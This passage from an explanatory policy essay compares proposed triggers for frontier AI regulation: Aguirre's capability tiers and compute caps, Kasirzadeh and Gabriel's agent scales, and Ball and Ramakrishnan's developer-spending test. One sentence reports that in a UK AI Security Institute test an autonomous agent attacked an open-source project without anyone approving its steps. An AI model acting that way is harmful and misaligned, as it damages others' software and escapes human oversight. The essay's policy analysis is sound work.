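| All three | Get approval for a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limits on risk, and a shutdown mechanism nobody can remove |

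A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aguirre would also prohibit any model that exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use, until countries agree to lift the cap. He would make developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could avoid this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

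Aguirre mainly wants to stop companies from building AGI that nobody can control, which explains the emphasis on combinations. Autonomy is a useful addition. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the agent attacked the open-source project because it could act for a long time without anyone approving its steps. A model that only answered questions could have advised a person on the same attack but couldn't have carried it out.

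The scheme is less suited to narrow dangers, because "intelligence" includes harmless skills. The chess program and biology model in the example fall into the same tier if neither is autonomous, because both count as strong in one property. Aguirre partly accepts this problem and suggests that an expert virology system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. But that exception amounts to a separate trigger for hazardous competence.

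Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on several scales instead of labelling them strong or weak. They give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same rating for autonomy, but rate Claude higher for "efficacy", an agent's power to affect its environment, because AlphaGo can change only a game of Go, while Claude can operate other software. They also note that efficacy can vary hugely with an agent's tools and surroundings. Aguirre's definition of autonomy partly accounts for this because it covers what a system could easily become, but a regulator would still have to decide which tools to assume.

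Enforcement is another difficulty. Koonin (2026) argues that limits on frontier development in general are fundamentally different to enforce from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, because compliance is hard to verify. Aguirre's answer is that only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and that the chips could report and restrict how much computation people do with them.

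This argument supports the compute caps better than it supports the tiers, because a chip can count operations but can't detect whether the resulting model is general or autonomous. Aguirre also acknowledges that better algorithms could require a lower cap or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They suggest that a law could count spending on compute instead, or combine the two tests with "and" or "or".

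Some argue that many dangers don't come from a single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone but could be dangerous when combined with the other.

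A company trigger also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The law could require the company to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with finance, where US regulators often set duties by the size of the institution because its products change quickly. Drug regulators, by contrast, assess individual drugs, which don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory.

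The proposal's sample clause still refers to both generality and competence. It counts only spending on models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and to match or surpass typical human reasoning or adaptability. These are aims of the research rather than measured properties of a model, so the trigger can be used before training, though a company near the limit would have a reason to describe its research narrowly.

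*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a month earlier, had cautioned against generic thresholds based on the developer. It pointed out that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as China's DeepSeek had shown. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, it noted, were relatively small by measures such as headcount. A general measure of size could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

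Counting only spending on advanced AI largely solves the problem with companies in other industries, but not the problem of developers that build dangerous models cheaply. Suppose large companies built the frontier model and the underestimated model in the example, and universities and start-ups built the rest. The company trigger would catch those two dangerous models with no false alarms, even if there were 100 small general models, but it would miss the biology model and the flaw-finding tool.

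Companies might also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from smaller developers. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the largest developers would need special rules anyway.

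A later design, described in Lawfare, would give these companies a role in writing the rules. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body supervised by the government, would set legally binding rules for all frontier developers. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. To address these concerns, Lawfare proposes careful design of the body's governance and supervision, including a right of appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

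Ball now has a personal interest in this debate. He is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*, and a company trigger would almost certainly cover OpenAI. He held no such post when the paper came out, shortly after he joined the White House.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which training one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would extend the law to a developer's other risky activities. California and New York already combine a model test with a revenue test for their heavier duties. A hybrid could also cover dangerous narrow models if a high hazard score alone triggered security and release duties for a developer of any size. The biology laboratory would then have to protect its model but not run the company-wide risk programme required of a frontier developer.
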